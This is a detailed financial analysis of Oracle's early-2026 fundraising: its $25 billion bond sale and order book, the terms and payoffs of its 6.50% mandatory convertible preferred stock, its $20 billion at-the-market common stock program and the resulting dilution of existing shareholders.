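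Some companies' bonds pay a higher coupon if a rating agency downgrades them. Neither Oracle's filing nor Informa Connect's summary of the terms mentions such an increase for these notes, so S&P's downgrade in July 2026 probably didn't raise Oracle's interest payments on them to compensate investors for the added risk. The summary lists a right for GE Vernova's investors to sell their notes back at 101% of face value after a change of control, but no such right for Oracle's. The binding terms are in an officers' certificate attached to Oracle's filing.

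Neither document mentions a limit on further borrowing. Oracle said in a press release that it did not expect to issue more bonds in 2026, but this was only a forecast. The filing also allows Oracle to spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, which would leave noteholders with a more indebted company and no extra data centers to bring in money for the interest.

### The order book

Banks begin a bond sale by suggesting a generous spread, known as initial price talk, and lower it if investors place plenty of orders. When Oracle sold bonds in September, TwentyFour estimated that initial price talk on the five- and ten-year notes was 35 to 40 basis points higher than necessary, and that the spread was still 5 to 10 basis points too high after the banks had lowered it.

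In February the banks lowered the spread on all seven fixed-rate series by 30 basis points, from 225 to 195 on the 40-year notes and from 175 to 145 on the ten-year notes. This reduced Oracle's interest by about $74 million a year compared with the initial spreads, but those were set high on purpose, so they are a poor baseline for measuring savings.

Informa Connect published orders for each series at their peak and after the banks had settled the price:

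| Due | Peak orders ($ billion) | Final orders ($ billion) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029, floating rate | 2.80 | 2.10 | 25% |
| 2029 | 12.20 | 12.05 | 1% |
| 2031 | 15.75 | 14.27 | 9% |
| 2033 | 16.60 | 13.65 | 18% |
| 2036 | 25.40 | 23.00 | 9% |
| 2046 | 15.10 | 10.30 | 32% |
| 2056 | 24.20 | 20.50 | 15% |
| 2066 | 17.40 | 12.77 | 27% |
| Total | 129.45 | 108.64 | 16% |

Other reports put the peak a little lower. IFR gave more than $125 billion, The Star up to $126 billion and TwentyFour about $129 billion. Informa Connect's total adds up the separate peaks for the eight series, which may have come at different times, so total orders at any one time may have peaked nearer $126 billion. Either figure beats the previous record of $125 billion, which Meta set in October 2025 with a $30 billion bond sale.

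Even the final $108.64 billion overstates how much investors wanted to lend. When a sale is popular, each buyer receives only part of its order. A fund that wants $20 million of notes and expects to get a quarter of its order will ask for $80 million. Final orders were 4.3 times the amount on sale, so if every investor had inflated its order by that much, real demand would have been $25 billion. Nobody outside the banks and funds knows how much investors inflated their orders.

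Investors can also withdraw before the banks close the book, and some place orders that stand only if the spread stays above a certain level. As the spread narrowed, total orders fell by about $21 billion. Orders for the 20-year notes fell by almost a third, while orders for the fixed-rate notes due in 2029 hardly fell, even though the spread on both narrowed by the same amount. Buyers of the longer notes seem to have been more sensitive to price, or to have inflated their orders more.

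Demand for the February sale was not unusually high for its size. Peak orders were about five times the amount sold, almost the same ratio as in September, when Bloomberg reported nearly $88 billion of orders for $18 billion of bonds. GE Vernova's final orders were 8.2 times its $2.6 billion sale. A senior banker told Informa Connect that the February orders showed how much money was "looking for a home", a remark partly about the bond market in general.

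The orders show that Oracle had no difficulty selling $25 billion at the final spreads, but they are much weaker evidence of how the notes would trade afterwards. Oracle's September bond sale also had a huge order book, yet TwentyFour reported that by the February sale, spreads on the September bonds had widened by 60 to 80 basis points from where Oracle sold them.

### The concession over Oracle's existing bonds

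A company selling new bonds usually has to offer slightly more yield than its existing bonds do, because otherwise investors could buy those instead. Bankers call this extra yield the new issue concession. IFR reported that Oracle's notes came with concessions, but Informa Connect calculated an average concession of -0.86 basis points, meaning Oracle paid very slightly less than its older bonds implied.

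The disagreement is probably about how to compare the bonds. Oracle paid a small concession if the new notes are compared with its existing bonds of similar maturity. The new ten-year notes had a spread of 145 basis points, against 140 for the bonds due in September 2035, and the new 40-year notes had 195, against 192 for the bonds due in September 2065.

Informa Connect then adjusted for differences between the old and new bonds. The new bonds mature about five months later, and investors normally want a slightly higher spread for a longer maturity. Some of the older bonds also traded well below face value. An investor who pays $91 for a bond can still claim $100 if the company defaults, so may accept a lower spread. After these adjustments, Informa Connect put the fair spread on the ten-year notes at exactly 145 basis points. Each adjustment is a judgment call of a few basis points, so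 the concession is best described as close to zero.

The gap between the spreads on the new notes and Oracle's existing bonds was close to zero only because the existing bonds had just become more expensive. According to TwentyFour, Oracle's existing ten-year bonds traded at a spread of around 175 basis points before the announcement, the same as the spread first proposed for the new notes. Spreads on the existing bonds then fell by about 30 basis points, as did those on the new notes during the sale. Most of the narrowing therefore probably reflected a change in how investors saw all of Oracle's debt rather than competition for these notes in particular.

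### Early trading

The rally was large for a borrower of Oracle's size. The Star reported that after Oracle announced the sale, one measure of its credit risk fell by the most since April 2021. But the rally had not erased the earlier losses, and the September bonds due in 2045 were still trading at about $91 per $100 of face value on the day of the sale.

TwentyFour argued that Oracle's bonds had been weak mainly because investors did not know how many more it would sell, and that the announcement removed this uncertainty. Some investors had expected $40 billion to $60 billion of new Oracle debt in 2026, so $25 billion was a relief. But Oracle announced its stock sales at the same time, which reduced how much it needed to borrow and also made its debt safer. The rally could have come from either the news about supply or the lower risk.

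Opinions differed on how much further the bonds could rise. Robert Schiffman and Alex Reid of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the spread on the 40-year notes might eventually narrow by 50 basis points from the initial 225. The banks cut the spread by 30 basis points before the sale closed, so buyers could benefit from at most another 20 if the forecast was right. The portfolio manager who had complained to IFR that "everyone owns it" did not expect the spread to narrow to the level of comparable companies. Oracle already had about $95 billion of debt in Bloomberg's index of US investment-grade bonds, more than any other company outside finance.

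Other companies' borrowing could also lower the price of Oracle's notes. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle sold about $93 billion of US investment-grade bonds in 2025, and JPMorgan expected AI and data center deals to reach about $300 billion a year for the next five years. Even if Oracle sold no more bonds, its noteholders would be competing with that new debt for buyers.

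## The $5 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock

Oracle raised the first $5 billion of its equity by selling mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend for about three years and then converts into common stock. It priced the sale on 2 February 2026, the same day as the bonds, and received the money on 5 February. When Oracle announced the plan, it called this sale a "modest portion" of the equity. The $5 billion was about a fifth of the equity it hoped to raise.

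### What Oracle sold

Oracle issued 50,000 shares of 6.50% Series D Mandatory Convertible Preferred Stock, each with a face value, or liquidation preference, of $100,000, according to its annual report for fiscal 2026 (Oracle, 2026). Few investors want to trade in units that large, so Oracle placed the preferred shares with Equiniti, a trust company, and sold 100 million depositary shares at $50. Each depositary share represents 1/2,000 of a preferred share and trades on the New York Stock Exchange under the symbol ORCL-PRD.

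Oracle may also have chosen the large face value for a legal reason. Its balance sheet lists only 1 million authorized preferred shares, so the company could not have issued 100 million shares at $50 each without raising that limit.

The dividend is 6.50% of face value a year, or $6,500 for each preferred share, $3.25 for each depositary share and $325 million in total. Payments are due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The first covered only the 70 days to mid-April 2026 and came to $1,263.89 per preferred share, or $63 million in total. A full quarter's dividend is $1,625 per preferred share, or about $81 million in total. If Oracle makes all twelve payments up to January 2029, it will have paid out about $957 million, and an investor who bought at the start will have received about $9.57 on each $50 depositary share.

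Oracle can pay the dividend in cash, common stock or a mix of the two. It paid the April dividend in cash and in June declared a cash dividend for July. Paying in stock would save cash, but Oracle would have to issue new shares on top of those it must issue at conversion.

### The conversion formula

The preferred stock converts automatically on 15 January 2029. The number of common shares that each preferred share becomes depends on P, the average price of Oracle's common stock shortly before that date:

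| Average price P | Common shares for each preferred share |
|---|---|
| Below $160.06 | 624.7657 |
| $160.06 to about $200.07 | $100,000 ÷ P |
| Above about $200.07 | 499.8126 |

Oracle's common stock closed at $160.06 on the day of the sale. At that price, 624.7657 shares are worth $100,000. The upper price limit is 25% higher, so 499.8126 shares are worth $100,000 there. Bankers call the 25% gap the conversion premium.

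To find P, Oracle takes the average share price on each of 20 consecutive trading days, giving more weight to prices at which more shares traded. The period begins on the 21st scheduled trading day before 15 January 2029. On the usual US market calendar, it would run from 13 December 2028 to 11 January 2029. Averaging over 20 days makes it harder to change the outcome by pushing the stock up or down on a single day.

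Holders receive their common stock after the period ends, so they still bear some price risk in between. If P is $180, a holder is due 555.5556 shares. If the stock has fallen to $170 by the time the shares arrive, they are worth $94,444 instead of $100,000.

The conversion rates are subject to "anti-dilution adjustments", according to the annual report. In securities of this kind, these usually cover events such as stock splits. If Oracle split each common share into two, the rates would double and the price limits would halve, leaving holders no better or worse off. Selling new common stock at the market price does not normally lead to an adjustment.

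### Who gains and who loses

The table below compares a $50 depositary share with $50 of common stock bought at $160.06 a share on the day of the sale. It leaves out dividends.

| Average price P | Common shares per preferred share | Value per preferred share | Value per depositary share | Value of $50 of common stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $116 | 624.7657 | $72,473 | $36.24 | $36.24 |
| $180 | 555.5556 | $100,000 | $50.00 | $56.23 |
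| $250 | 499.8126 | $124,953 | $62.48 | $78.10 |

At a share price of $116, the preferred holders receive common stock worth about $3.6 billion for the $5 billion they paid, and they bear the whole loss. The number of shares Oracle must issue stops rising once the price falls below $160.06. Without that cap, a falling price would force Oracle to issue more and more stock, which could push the price down further.

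At $180, the common stock is up 12.5% from $160.06, but the preferred holders have gained nothing because Oracle delivers fewer shares as the price rises. If Oracle had sold $5 billion of common stock at $160.06 instead, the buyers would have gained about $620 million. With the preferred stock, that gain stays with Oracle's existing shareholders.

At $250, the preferred holders make 25%, compared with 56% for someone who bought common stock on the day of the sale. Above $200.07, the preferred holders end up with 80% of what the same money in common stock would be worth, because 499.8126 shares is 80% of 624.7657.

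Dividends improve these results. With all twelve payments included, an investor who bought at $50 ends up with $45.81 if P is $116, a loss of about 8%, and breaks even at a common stock price of about $129.

Each preferred share has the same payoff as owning 624.7657 common shares, selling Oracle call options (rights to buy a stock at a set price) on all of them at $160.06, and receiving in return call options on 499.8126 shares at about $200.07. The options sold are worth more than those received, and the higher dividend compensates the holder for the difference. A $50 depositary share pays $3.25 a year, while $50 of common stock would pay about $0.62 at Oracle's current dividend.

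### Early conversion and takeovers

Holders may convert before January 2029, but they then receive only 499.8126 common shares for each preferred share, whatever the stock price. At $116, converting a preferred share early would give the holder stock worth about $58,000, compared with about $72,500 in January 2029 if the price stayed the same. The holder would also give up the remaining dividends. Even when the stock is well above $200.07, a holder who wants to exit will usually do better by selling the depositary shares, since another investor will pay for the dividends still to come. All 50,000 preferred shares were still outstanding on 31 May 2026.

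Oracle cannot redeem the preferred stock before it converts. Even if the company recovers quickly and could raise money more cheaply, it must keep paying 6.50% on any shares that holders have not converted.

A takeover of Oracle would probably count as what the annual report calls a "fundamental change". Holders could then convert within a set period at a special rate defined in the document that created the preferred stock. They would also receive compensation for unpaid dividends and for those they would have earned up to January 2029. If a takeover closed in mid-January 2028, for instance, four quarterly dividends would remain, worth $6,500 per preferred share before any reduction for early payment. Without this provision, a buyer could take over Oracle soon after the preferred stock was sold and deprive holders of most of the income they had paid for.

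### Missed dividends and rank

Oracle pays a dividend on the preferred stock only if its board declares one. Skipping a dividend would not put Oracle in default, as missing a bond payment would. But the dividends are cumulative, so Oracle would still owe holders any it skipped. Companies with preferred stock generally can't pay dividends on their common stock until they have made up the missed payments, which gives the board a strong reason to keep paying.

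Preferred holders can vote only in limited circumstances. For example, holders of preferred stock listed in New York can usually elect two directors once the company has missed six quarterly dividends.

If Oracle failed before January 2029, the preferred holders would be paid after all its lenders and before its common shareholders. They could claim $100,000 per preferred share plus unpaid dividends. This protection may be worth little, because a company that cannot repay its lenders in full has nothing left for preferred holders. The priority also ends on conversion, so it doesn't protect a holder whose shares convert at $116.

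### Why Oracle chose this over common stock

If Oracle had sold $5 billion of common stock at $160.06, it would have issued 31.2 million shares. With the preferred stock it will issue between 25.0 million and 31.2 million, as long as it pays the dividends in cash and nothing triggers an adjustment. Existing shareholders therefore give up a smaller part of the company if the stock recovers.

In exchange, Oracle pays higher dividends for three years. Dividends on 31.2 million common shares would cost about $62 million a year, compared with $325 million on the preferred stock, a difference of about $770 million over the life of the security. The shares that Oracle avoids issuing are worth that much if P is about $185. The preferred stock will have been cheaper for existing shareholders than common stock sold at $160.06 only if P is above about $185. This comparison ignores the time value of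 money and assumes that Oracle could have sold $5 billion of common stock at once without accepting a discount, which is unlikely.

The choice of preferred stock is also weak evidence that Oracle's managers were not selling stock because they thought it was overpriced. If they had expected the price to fall, they would have done better to sell common shares at $160.06 and save the $770 million. Choosing the preferred stock makes more sense if they expected the price to rise by more than about 15%. The evidence is weak because, on the same day, Oracle set up a program to sell four times as much common stock.

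Speed probably mattered as well. Oracle could sell common stock only gradually through its brokers, whereas the preferred stock raised $5 billion within the week. Bond buyers therefore had some new equity ranking below their bonds, regardless of what Oracle decided later.

### Why Oracle chose this over a convertible bond

Investors in an ordinary convertible bond, like the notes Amazon proposed in December, get their money back if the stock does badly, so they accept a lower interest rate than on the company's other bonds. Oracle would almost certainly have paid less than 6.50% a year on an ordinary convertible, and it could have deducted the interest from its taxable income.

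The drawback is that Oracle would have to repay the bond if its stock did badly, when repayment would be hardest. Suppose Oracle had sold a $5 billion convertible bond due in January 2029 and its stock was then at $116. Investors would want their $5 billion in cash, a month before another $3.5 billion of notes came due. With the preferred stock, Oracle would instead deliver 31.2 million new shares, without having to repay the $5 billion.

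Rating agencies recognize this difference when they decide how much of a mixed security to treat as equity, which is usually none, half or all of it. S&P, Moody's and Fitch generally count preferred stock entirely as equity if it must become common stock within about three years. They treat most ordinary convertible bonds as debt, since the company may have to repay them. S&P's lower leverage forecast in July is consistent with counting the preferred stock as equity.

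Oracle had EBITDA of about $30 billion, so borrowing the $5 billion would have added only about 0.17 to its ratio of debt to EBITDA. If half of the preferred stock counted as equity, it would have added about 0.08. The preferred stock helped protect Oracle's rating but could not have done so alone.

### Effects on Oracle's accounts

Oracle records the preferred stock as equity on its balance sheet, at $4,954 million. This is the $5 billion investors paid minus about $46 million of costs, which were 0.9% of the sale. The preferred stock made up about 12% of Oracle's own stockholders' equity of $42.5 billion at the end of May 2026.

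Oracle subtracts the preferred dividends from net income to calculate the profit that belongs to common shareholders, rather than including them in the $4.6 billion of interest expense it reported for fiscal 2026. It subtracted $103 million for the year, $40 million more than it had paid in cash, because it also counted dividends that had built up since the April payment. The deduction lowered basic earnings per share by about 4 cents, to $5.94.

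Companies also publish diluted earnings per share, which accounts for shares they may have to issue later. For convertible preferred stock, the company does the calculation as if the stock had already converted, adding the new shares to the total and the saved dividends back to profit. It includes the conversion only if doing so lowers earnings per share.

In Oracle's case, counting the conversion would raise diluted earnings per share. Conversion would save $325 million a year and create at most 31.2 million shares, so each new share would add at least $10.40 of profit, well above what Oracle earns per share. Oracle's published diluted figure of $5.83 matches a calculation that leaves the conversion out. Investors who look only at diluted earnings per share therefore won't see the effect of the 25 million to 31 million new shares until 2029, unless Oracle's earnings per share rise above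 $10.40 first.

### The sale

Citigroup led the sale, with Bank of America, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, HSBC and JPMorgan. On Monday morning the banks offered investors a dividend of between 6.25% and 7.25%. They had already fixed the size of the sale and the 25% premium, leaving the dividend as the only main term to settle. IFR described this as a deliberate strategy.

The final dividend rate of 6.50% was near the bottom of the range. Each quarter of a percentage point costs Oracle $12.5 million a year, so the company saves $37.5 million a year compared with the top of the range, or about $110 million by January 2029. But the top of the range was probably generous to investors, as the initial spreads on the bonds were.

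Most sales of this kind include a greenshoe, an option for the banks to buy extra securities, typically 15% of the original amount. Oracle did not include one, though a typical greenshoe would have let it raise $5.75 billion. Bankers who worked on the sale told IFR that the company could certainly have raised more. They had an interest in making the sale look successful, but the dividend was near the bottom of the range, which supports their claim. In March, Oracle reported a "record order book" for the $30 billion it had raised in February. That total included the much larger bond sale, so the order book is weak evidence of demand for the preferred stock.

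The same bankers said that a wide range of investors bought it, and these had different reasons to do so:

| Type of investor | Likely attraction |
|---|---|
| Equity-income funds | A dividend about five times what Oracle's common stock paid |
| Other stock funds that buy and hold | A stake in Oracle's recovery, with income while they wait |
| Convertible arbitrage funds | A chance to collect the dividend while offsetting most of the stock's movements |
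| Bond funds that can also buy equity | More income than Oracle's bonds, in return for more risk |

Convertible arbitrage funds buy the preferred stock and sell borrowed common shares. If the common stock falls, they lose on the preferred stock but can buy back the borrowed shares for less. They try to balance the two positions so that the dividend makes up most of their profit, and they adjust the number of borrowed shares as the common stock's price moves.

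A bond fund could instead have bought Oracle's three-year notes, sold on the same day, which paid 4.55% a year and which Oracle had to repay in full. The preferred stock paid about two percentage points more but exposed its buyers to any fall in Oracle's common stock below $160.06. The extra income alone would be poor compensation for that risk, but buyers accepted it because they would also share in any rise above $200.07.

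The main precedent was Boeing's sale of $5.75 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock in late 2024, part of a larger equity sale to pay down debt. Oracle's issue was among the largest ever, and with a greenshoe (an option for the underwriters to buy additional shares) it could have equaled Boeing's. Alphabet and Meta sold larger issues of mandatory convertible preferred stock later in 2026.

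### Trading since February

Buyers soon had a paper loss. Oracle's common stock was at $136.48 by the end of that week, and at that price the stock due on each depositary share would be worth $42.63. But buyers also had nearly three years of dividends ahead of them.

The monthly closing prices below come from *Oracle Corporation Depositary Shares, each representing a 1/2,000th interest in a share* (2026), a page on the website of Upstox, an Indian broker.

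| End of month, 2026 | Price of ORCL-PRD | Change from $50 |
|---|---|---|
| February | $45.84 | -8.3% |
| March | $45.72 | -8.6% |
| April | $48.82 | -2.4% |
| May | $64.26 | +28.5% |
| June | $45.07 | -9.9% |
| July | $41.87 | -16.3% |
| August | $47.35 | -5.3% |
| September | $43.99 | -12.0% |
| October | $41.20 | -17.6% |
| 13 November | $40.23 | -19.5% |

By the end of May, Oracle's common stock had risen to $225.78, 41% above its price on the day of the sale, while the depositary shares had gained 28.5%. A holder who converted then would have received stock worth $56.42 for each depositary share, almost $8 less than the depositary share's market price. Eleven dividends totaling $8.94 were still to come, which accounts for most of the gap.

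In June the depositary shares lost 30%, more in dollars than they had gained in May. On 10 June, Oracle published its annual results and said it expected to raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027 from debt and equity. The timing suggests the new funding plan may have contributed to the fall, but monthly prices cannot separate its effect from that of other news. Over their first nine months, the depositary shares traded between $37.20 and $70.41, a very wide range for a security with a fixed dividend. Most of their value comes from the common stock that holders will receive, so their price rises and falls with that of Oracle's common stock.

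A new buyer paying $40.23 gets a dividend yield of about 8.1% a year. Nine payments totaling $7.31 remained after 13 November. If Oracle makes all of them, that buyer will break even if the common stock is at about $105 in January 2029. The original buyers, who paid $50 and have already received some dividends, need the common stock to be at about $129.

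## The $20 billion of common stock sold on the market

Oracle raised $5 billion from preferred stock within a week, but it didn't raise the other $20 billion of equity until the summer. It sold that amount in common stock under its at-the-market (ATM) program between June and the end of August.

### How the program worked

The banks that ran the program acted as Oracle's agents, selling the shares for a commission instead of buying them first. Each round of selling began with a placement notice, in which Oracle told an agent how many shares to sell, over what period and at what minimum price. The agent then sold the shares through ordinary trading, so someone who bought Oracle stock that day would not normally have known whether the shares were new.

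Suppose Oracle asked an agent to sell 1 million shares for at least $140 each, and the agent sold them for an average of $143. The buyers would pay $143 million. The agent could keep up to 0.50% of that, or $715,000, and Oracle would receive the rest one business day after each trade. If the share price dropped below $140, the agent would have to stop selling until the price recovered or Oracle lowered the minimum.

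The agreement also let Oracle arrange sales that would settle later, which can help a company that likes the current share price but doesn't need the money yet. Oracle had received the cash for all $20 billion by 31 August, so it had no such sales outstanding.

In accounts published in September, Oracle (2026) reported net proceeds of $19,909 million. The sales therefore cost about $91 million, or 0.46% of the $20 billion total, which is close to the maximum commission.

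### How a single large sale differs

In an underwritten offering, banks buy all the new shares from the company at an agreed price and resell them to investors. The company knows at once how much it will raise, and the banks bear the loss if they can't resell the shares at that price. In return, the company usually accepts less than the market price. When Oracle sold stock this way in November, it got $116 a share, 11.2% below the previous Friday's close, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes for Nov. 4* (2026).

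An ATM program has no such discount, but it is slow. At the closing price on 2 February, $20 billion was 125 million shares. Walen (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE:ORCL) Shares Up 1.8%*, reported that investors traded an average of about 29 million Oracle shares a day around the middle of July. If the agents had sold no more than a tenth of that volume each day, they would have needed about two months.

The company also bears the risk that the share price will fall before it finishes selling. Because investors know more shares are coming, some may sell early or wait to buy, which lowers the price the company receives. An underwritten offering puts similar pressure on the price, but usually for only a few days.

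In February, IFR wrote that Oracle's funding package had removed an "overhang" on the stock, because the company had been vague about how it would pay for its data centers. But the ATM program created a different overhang, since investors did not know when Oracle would start selling shares.

### The wait and the June funding plan

Oracle had little immediate need for the money in the spring. It had just raised $30 billion from the bonds and preferred stock, and it still held $31.3 billion of cash at the end of May. Its share price had also fallen sharply in the first week of February, which gave it another reason to wait.

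In June, Oracle (2026) said it expected to raise $40 billion in fiscal 2027, including the $20 billion ATM program. It also repeated that it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026.

The $50 billion February plan and the $40 billion June plan both included the $20 billion of common stock, so together they came to about $70 billion, of which Oracle had already raised $30 billion. Oracle did not say how it would divide the new $20 billion between debt and equity. It had forecast no more debt in 2026, which would have delayed any borrowing until the first five months of 2027, but it borrowed in November.

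Oracle's shares fell after the news. They had been at $201.26, according to Baystreet.ca's *Oracles Stock Falls On Plan To Raise 20 Billion*, and RTTNews reported a price of $183.18 before the market opened on 11 June. The drop reduced Oracle's market value by about $52 billion, more than the total it planned to raise.

Investors already knew about half of the $40 billion, and Oracle's revenue forecast of $90 billion for fiscal 2027 was slightly above analysts' estimates. But the other $20 billion and the scale of the spending were new. Oracle forecast about $70 billion of net cash capital expenditure for fiscal 2027, Herald Business reported, compared with $47.7 billion in fiscal 2026. This measure leaves out spending that customers fund in advance and adjusts for short-term financing from suppliers. Seo Sang-young, a researcher at Mirae Asset Securities, told the paper that investors were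 worried about future cash flow and dilution.

### How many shares Oracle sold, and at what price

In its September results, Oracle (2026) announced that it had completed the $20 billion sale during the quarter. The release does not give the number of shares, the average price or the date selling began, but readers can estimate them from Oracle's other figures.

Oracle had 2,880 million common shares on 12 June, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). It then paid a dividend of $0.50 a share to everyone who owned common stock on 10 July. Dividend payments for the quarter totaled $1,565 million, of which about $81 million went to holders of the preferred stock. The remaining $1,484 million would cover about 2,967 million common shares, so Oracle had added about 87 million shares in four weeks.

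Oracle had an average of 2,966 million common shares over the quarter, 86 million more than on 12 June. Few of the new shares existed in the first half of June, so the number later in the quarter must have been well above that average. If the agents sold at a fairly steady pace, the number of shares between 10 July and the end of August averaged about 130 million to 140 million above the 12 June figure.

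Judging by these figures, Oracle sold about 140 million shares at an average price of a little over $140. The estimate could be off by about 10% in either direction because it depends on how quickly the agents sold. Employees also received some new shares, so the number sold to investors would be slightly lower and the average price slightly higher.

On this estimate, Oracle had sold about 60% of the shares by 10 July. It probably started selling within days or weeks of announcing the June plan.

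Oracle's share price fell steeply over the summer. Walen reported a price of $126.48 on 17 July. Ten days later, the stock rose 4.4% to about $120, according to Ryder (2026) in *Oracle (NYSE:ORCL) Stock Price Up 4.4%*, so the previous close was about $115, 43% below the price before the June plan.

Oracle's own selling may have contributed to the fall. Investors traded 29 million shares a day, or roughly 850 million between 11 June and 24 July. If Oracle sold all of its 140 million shares in those weeks, it accounted for about a sixth of the trading. But investors had other reasons to sell, including the higher spending forecast and S&P's downgrade in July, and the available prices don't show how much each factor contributed.

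Oracle could have stopped selling as the share price fell, but it completed the program, probably in part to protect its credit rating. S&P had included the $20 billion in its forecast of Oracle's leverage, so leaving the program unfinished would have weakened the case for an investment-grade rating just after a downgrade.

### What Oracle gained or lost by waiting

The table compares the estimated result with what Oracle would have needed to sell at earlier market prices. It excludes commissions and any effect of Oracle's selling on the price.

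| Date in 2026 | Share price | Shares needed to raise $20 billion (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January, before the February plan | $164.58 | 122 |
| End of the first week of February | $136.48 | 147 |
| End of May | $225.78 | 89 |
| Just before the June plan | $201.26 | 99 |
| June to August, estimated average | About $143 | About 140 |

Oracle issued 140 million shares to raise about $20 billion, about 18 million more than it would have needed at the 30 January price of $164.58. At that price, the 140 million shares would have raised about $23 billion.

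But Oracle could not have sold $20 billion of stock at $164.58. It announced the program only after the shares had traded at that price, and they fell 17% within the week. If it had instead arranged an underwritten offering in which it accepted the same discount to the January price as it did in November, 11.2%, it would have received about $146 a share. That is close to what it probably got by waiting, and a sale twice the size of November's might have needed a larger discount.

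Starting the sale in the first week of February would not have helped much either, because the shares had already fallen to $136.48. Oracle would have received the cash earlier but would also have paid an extra quarterly dividend of about $70 million on the new shares.

Waiting cost Oracle money mainly because it missed the high prices in May. At the end-of-May price, it could have raised the same amount with about 50 million fewer shares. That is easy to see in hindsight, but Oracle probably could not have sold everything near the peak. Companies usually avoid selling stock while they know important results that investors don't, and Oracle's financial year ended on 31 May. Selling so many shares would also have held back the rise in the price. Still, Oracle could have sold some of them in the spring, which would have reduced its exposure to the fall in June.

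### Chips that customers pay for

Oracle could wait partly because some customers were now prepaying for their chips or supplying their own. These contracts again accounted for most of the growth in contracted revenue between March and May, and by June the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in them totaled $75 billion.

Suppose a contract needs $1 billion of chips. Normally Oracle spends the $1 billion at the start and earns it back over several years. If the customer prepays, Oracle receives $1 billion and spends it on the chips. Its operating cash flow and capital expenditure each rise by $1 billion, so its free cash flow is unchanged. If the customer supplies the chips, Oracle neither receives nor spends the $1 billion. Whether the customer prepays or supplies the chips, Oracle still has to provide the data center, but it doesn't need to raise money for the chips.

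Oracle's accounts show how much difference the prepayments made. The amounts below are in billions of dollars, and contracted revenue is the total at the end of each quarter.

| | December 2025–February 2026 | March–May 2026 | June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.2 | 19.2 | 19.3 |
| Cash from operations | 7.2 | 14.6 | 23.1 |
| Customer prepayments included in that cash | 0 | 4.6 | 11.4 |
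| Capital expenditure | 18.6 | 16.5 | 28.5 |
| Free cash flow | -11.5 | -1.9 | -5.4 |
| Free cash flow without the prepayments | -11.5 | -6.5 | -16.8 |
| Contracted revenue | 553 | 638 | 664 |

The table includes only prepayments that accounting rules treat partly as loans from the customer, because the customer pays long before receiving the service. These totaled $16 billion over six months, not far short of what Oracle raised from the ATM program. Without them, Oracle's free cash flow for those six months would have been about -$23 billion instead of -$7 billion, assuming it still bought the same chips. It might instead have bought fewer chips or not signed some of the contracts.

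Oracle called its operating cash flow for June to August a record, up 184% from a year earlier. The prepayments also account for most of that increase. Without them, operating cash flow was $11.7 billion, up 44%.

Oracle pays no cash interest on prepayments and issues no shares for them, which gives them an advantage over bonds and stock. It also loses less if a customer gets into trouble, since the customer has already paid for the chips. But Oracle owes the customer computing power in return. In later years it will record revenue for which it has already received and spent the cash, so its operating cash flow will then be low relative to its revenue.

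Oracle records this obligation as a liability on its balance sheet. Between May and August, its short-term deferred revenue (money received for services it has yet to provide) rose by $4.8 billion, and its "other" long-term liabilities rose by $12 billion. Prepayments probably account for much of both increases.

Oracle signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in the August quarter and said it had structured them so that it would not have to raise more capital than planned. The older contracts still required a great deal of money. Oracle's net cash capital expenditure was $18 billion for the quarter, out of a forecast of about $70 billion for the year, which left about $52 billion to spend in the next nine months.

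### The effect on the balance sheet

Stockholders' equity is the accounting value of everything a company owns minus everything it owes. Oracle's rose from $43.1 billion at the end of May to $67.2 billion at the end of August. Both totals include a small amount that belongs to outside investors in Oracle's subsidiaries.

| Change in stockholders' equity, June–August 2026 | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|
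| Common stock sold through the ATM program | +19.9 |
| Net income | +4.8 |
| Stock-based pay for employees | +1.1 |
| Dividends paid | -1.6 |
| Other changes | -0.1 |
| Total | +24.1 |

The stock sale accounts for more than four fifths of the increase. Most of the rest came from earnings Oracle kept instead of paying out as dividends.

Oracle's debt fell from $129.5 billion to $125.3 billion over the same three months, as it repaid $4.2 billion of notes and loans. Its debt for every dollar of equity fell from about $3 in May to less than $2 in August. The ratio that rating agencies watch most closely, debt to EBITDA, improved much less. Selling stock changes neither debt nor EBITDA, so it improves the ratio only if the company uses the cash to repay debt or avoid new borrowing.

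Oracle also kept some of the money as cash. Its cash, including restricted cash, which it can use only for particular purposes, rose by $7.6 billion to $38.9 billion. It would have fallen to $19 billion without the stock sale if spending and debt repayments had stayed the same.

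## What the new shares cost existing shareholders

An investor who held the same Oracle shares from November 2025 to the end of August 2026 ended up owning about 5% less of the company. That did not necessarily make the investor poorer, since "dilution" can mean a smaller fraction of the ownership and votes, lower earnings per share, or value lost when a company sells stock too cheaply.

### Three meanings of dilution

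Suppose a company is worth $100 million and has 10 million shares, so each share is worth $10. A holder of 100,000 shares owns 1% of the company, worth $1 million. The company then sells 1 million new shares at $10. It now has 11 million shares and is worth $110 million, including the new cash. The holder now owns about 0.91% of the company, but that stake is still worth $1 million.

If the company had sold the new shares for $8, it would be worth $108 million and each share $9.82. The holder would have lost about $18,000 to the buyers. At $12 the holder would have gained about the same amount from them. In general, if a company with N shares worth V each sells n new shares at a price P, the value of each old share changes by

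n × (P − V) ÷ (N + n).

The change is zero when P equals V, however many shares the company sells. The formula assumes that each dollar raised is still worth a dollar after the company spends it.

Earnings per share can fall even when the new shares sell at a fair price. If the company earned $5 million before the sale, or $0.50 a share, the same profit spread over 11 million shares is about $0.45 a share. Earnings per share return to $0.50 once the new $10 million earns $500,000 a year, which may take a year or more if the money is spent on a data center.

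### The February forecast

In its prospectus for the ATM program, Oracle based its calculation on the 2,872,573,090 shares outstanding on 30 November 2025. Raising $20 billion at the 30 January closing price of $164.58 would take 121,521,448 new shares, an increase of 4.2%. The table shows the same calculation at other prices.

| Average sale price | New shares (millions) | Increase in share count | Fall in an existing holder's fraction |
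|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 100.0 | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| $164.58 | 121.5 | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| $136 | 147.1 | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| $116 | 172.4 | 6.0% | 5.7% |

The preferred stock will convert into 25.0 million to 31.2 million shares in January 2029, depending on the share price, which is 0.9% to 1.1% of the November 2025 share count. If the common stock had sold at $164.58, the whole equity half of the February plan would have increased the number of shares by 5.1% to 5.3%.

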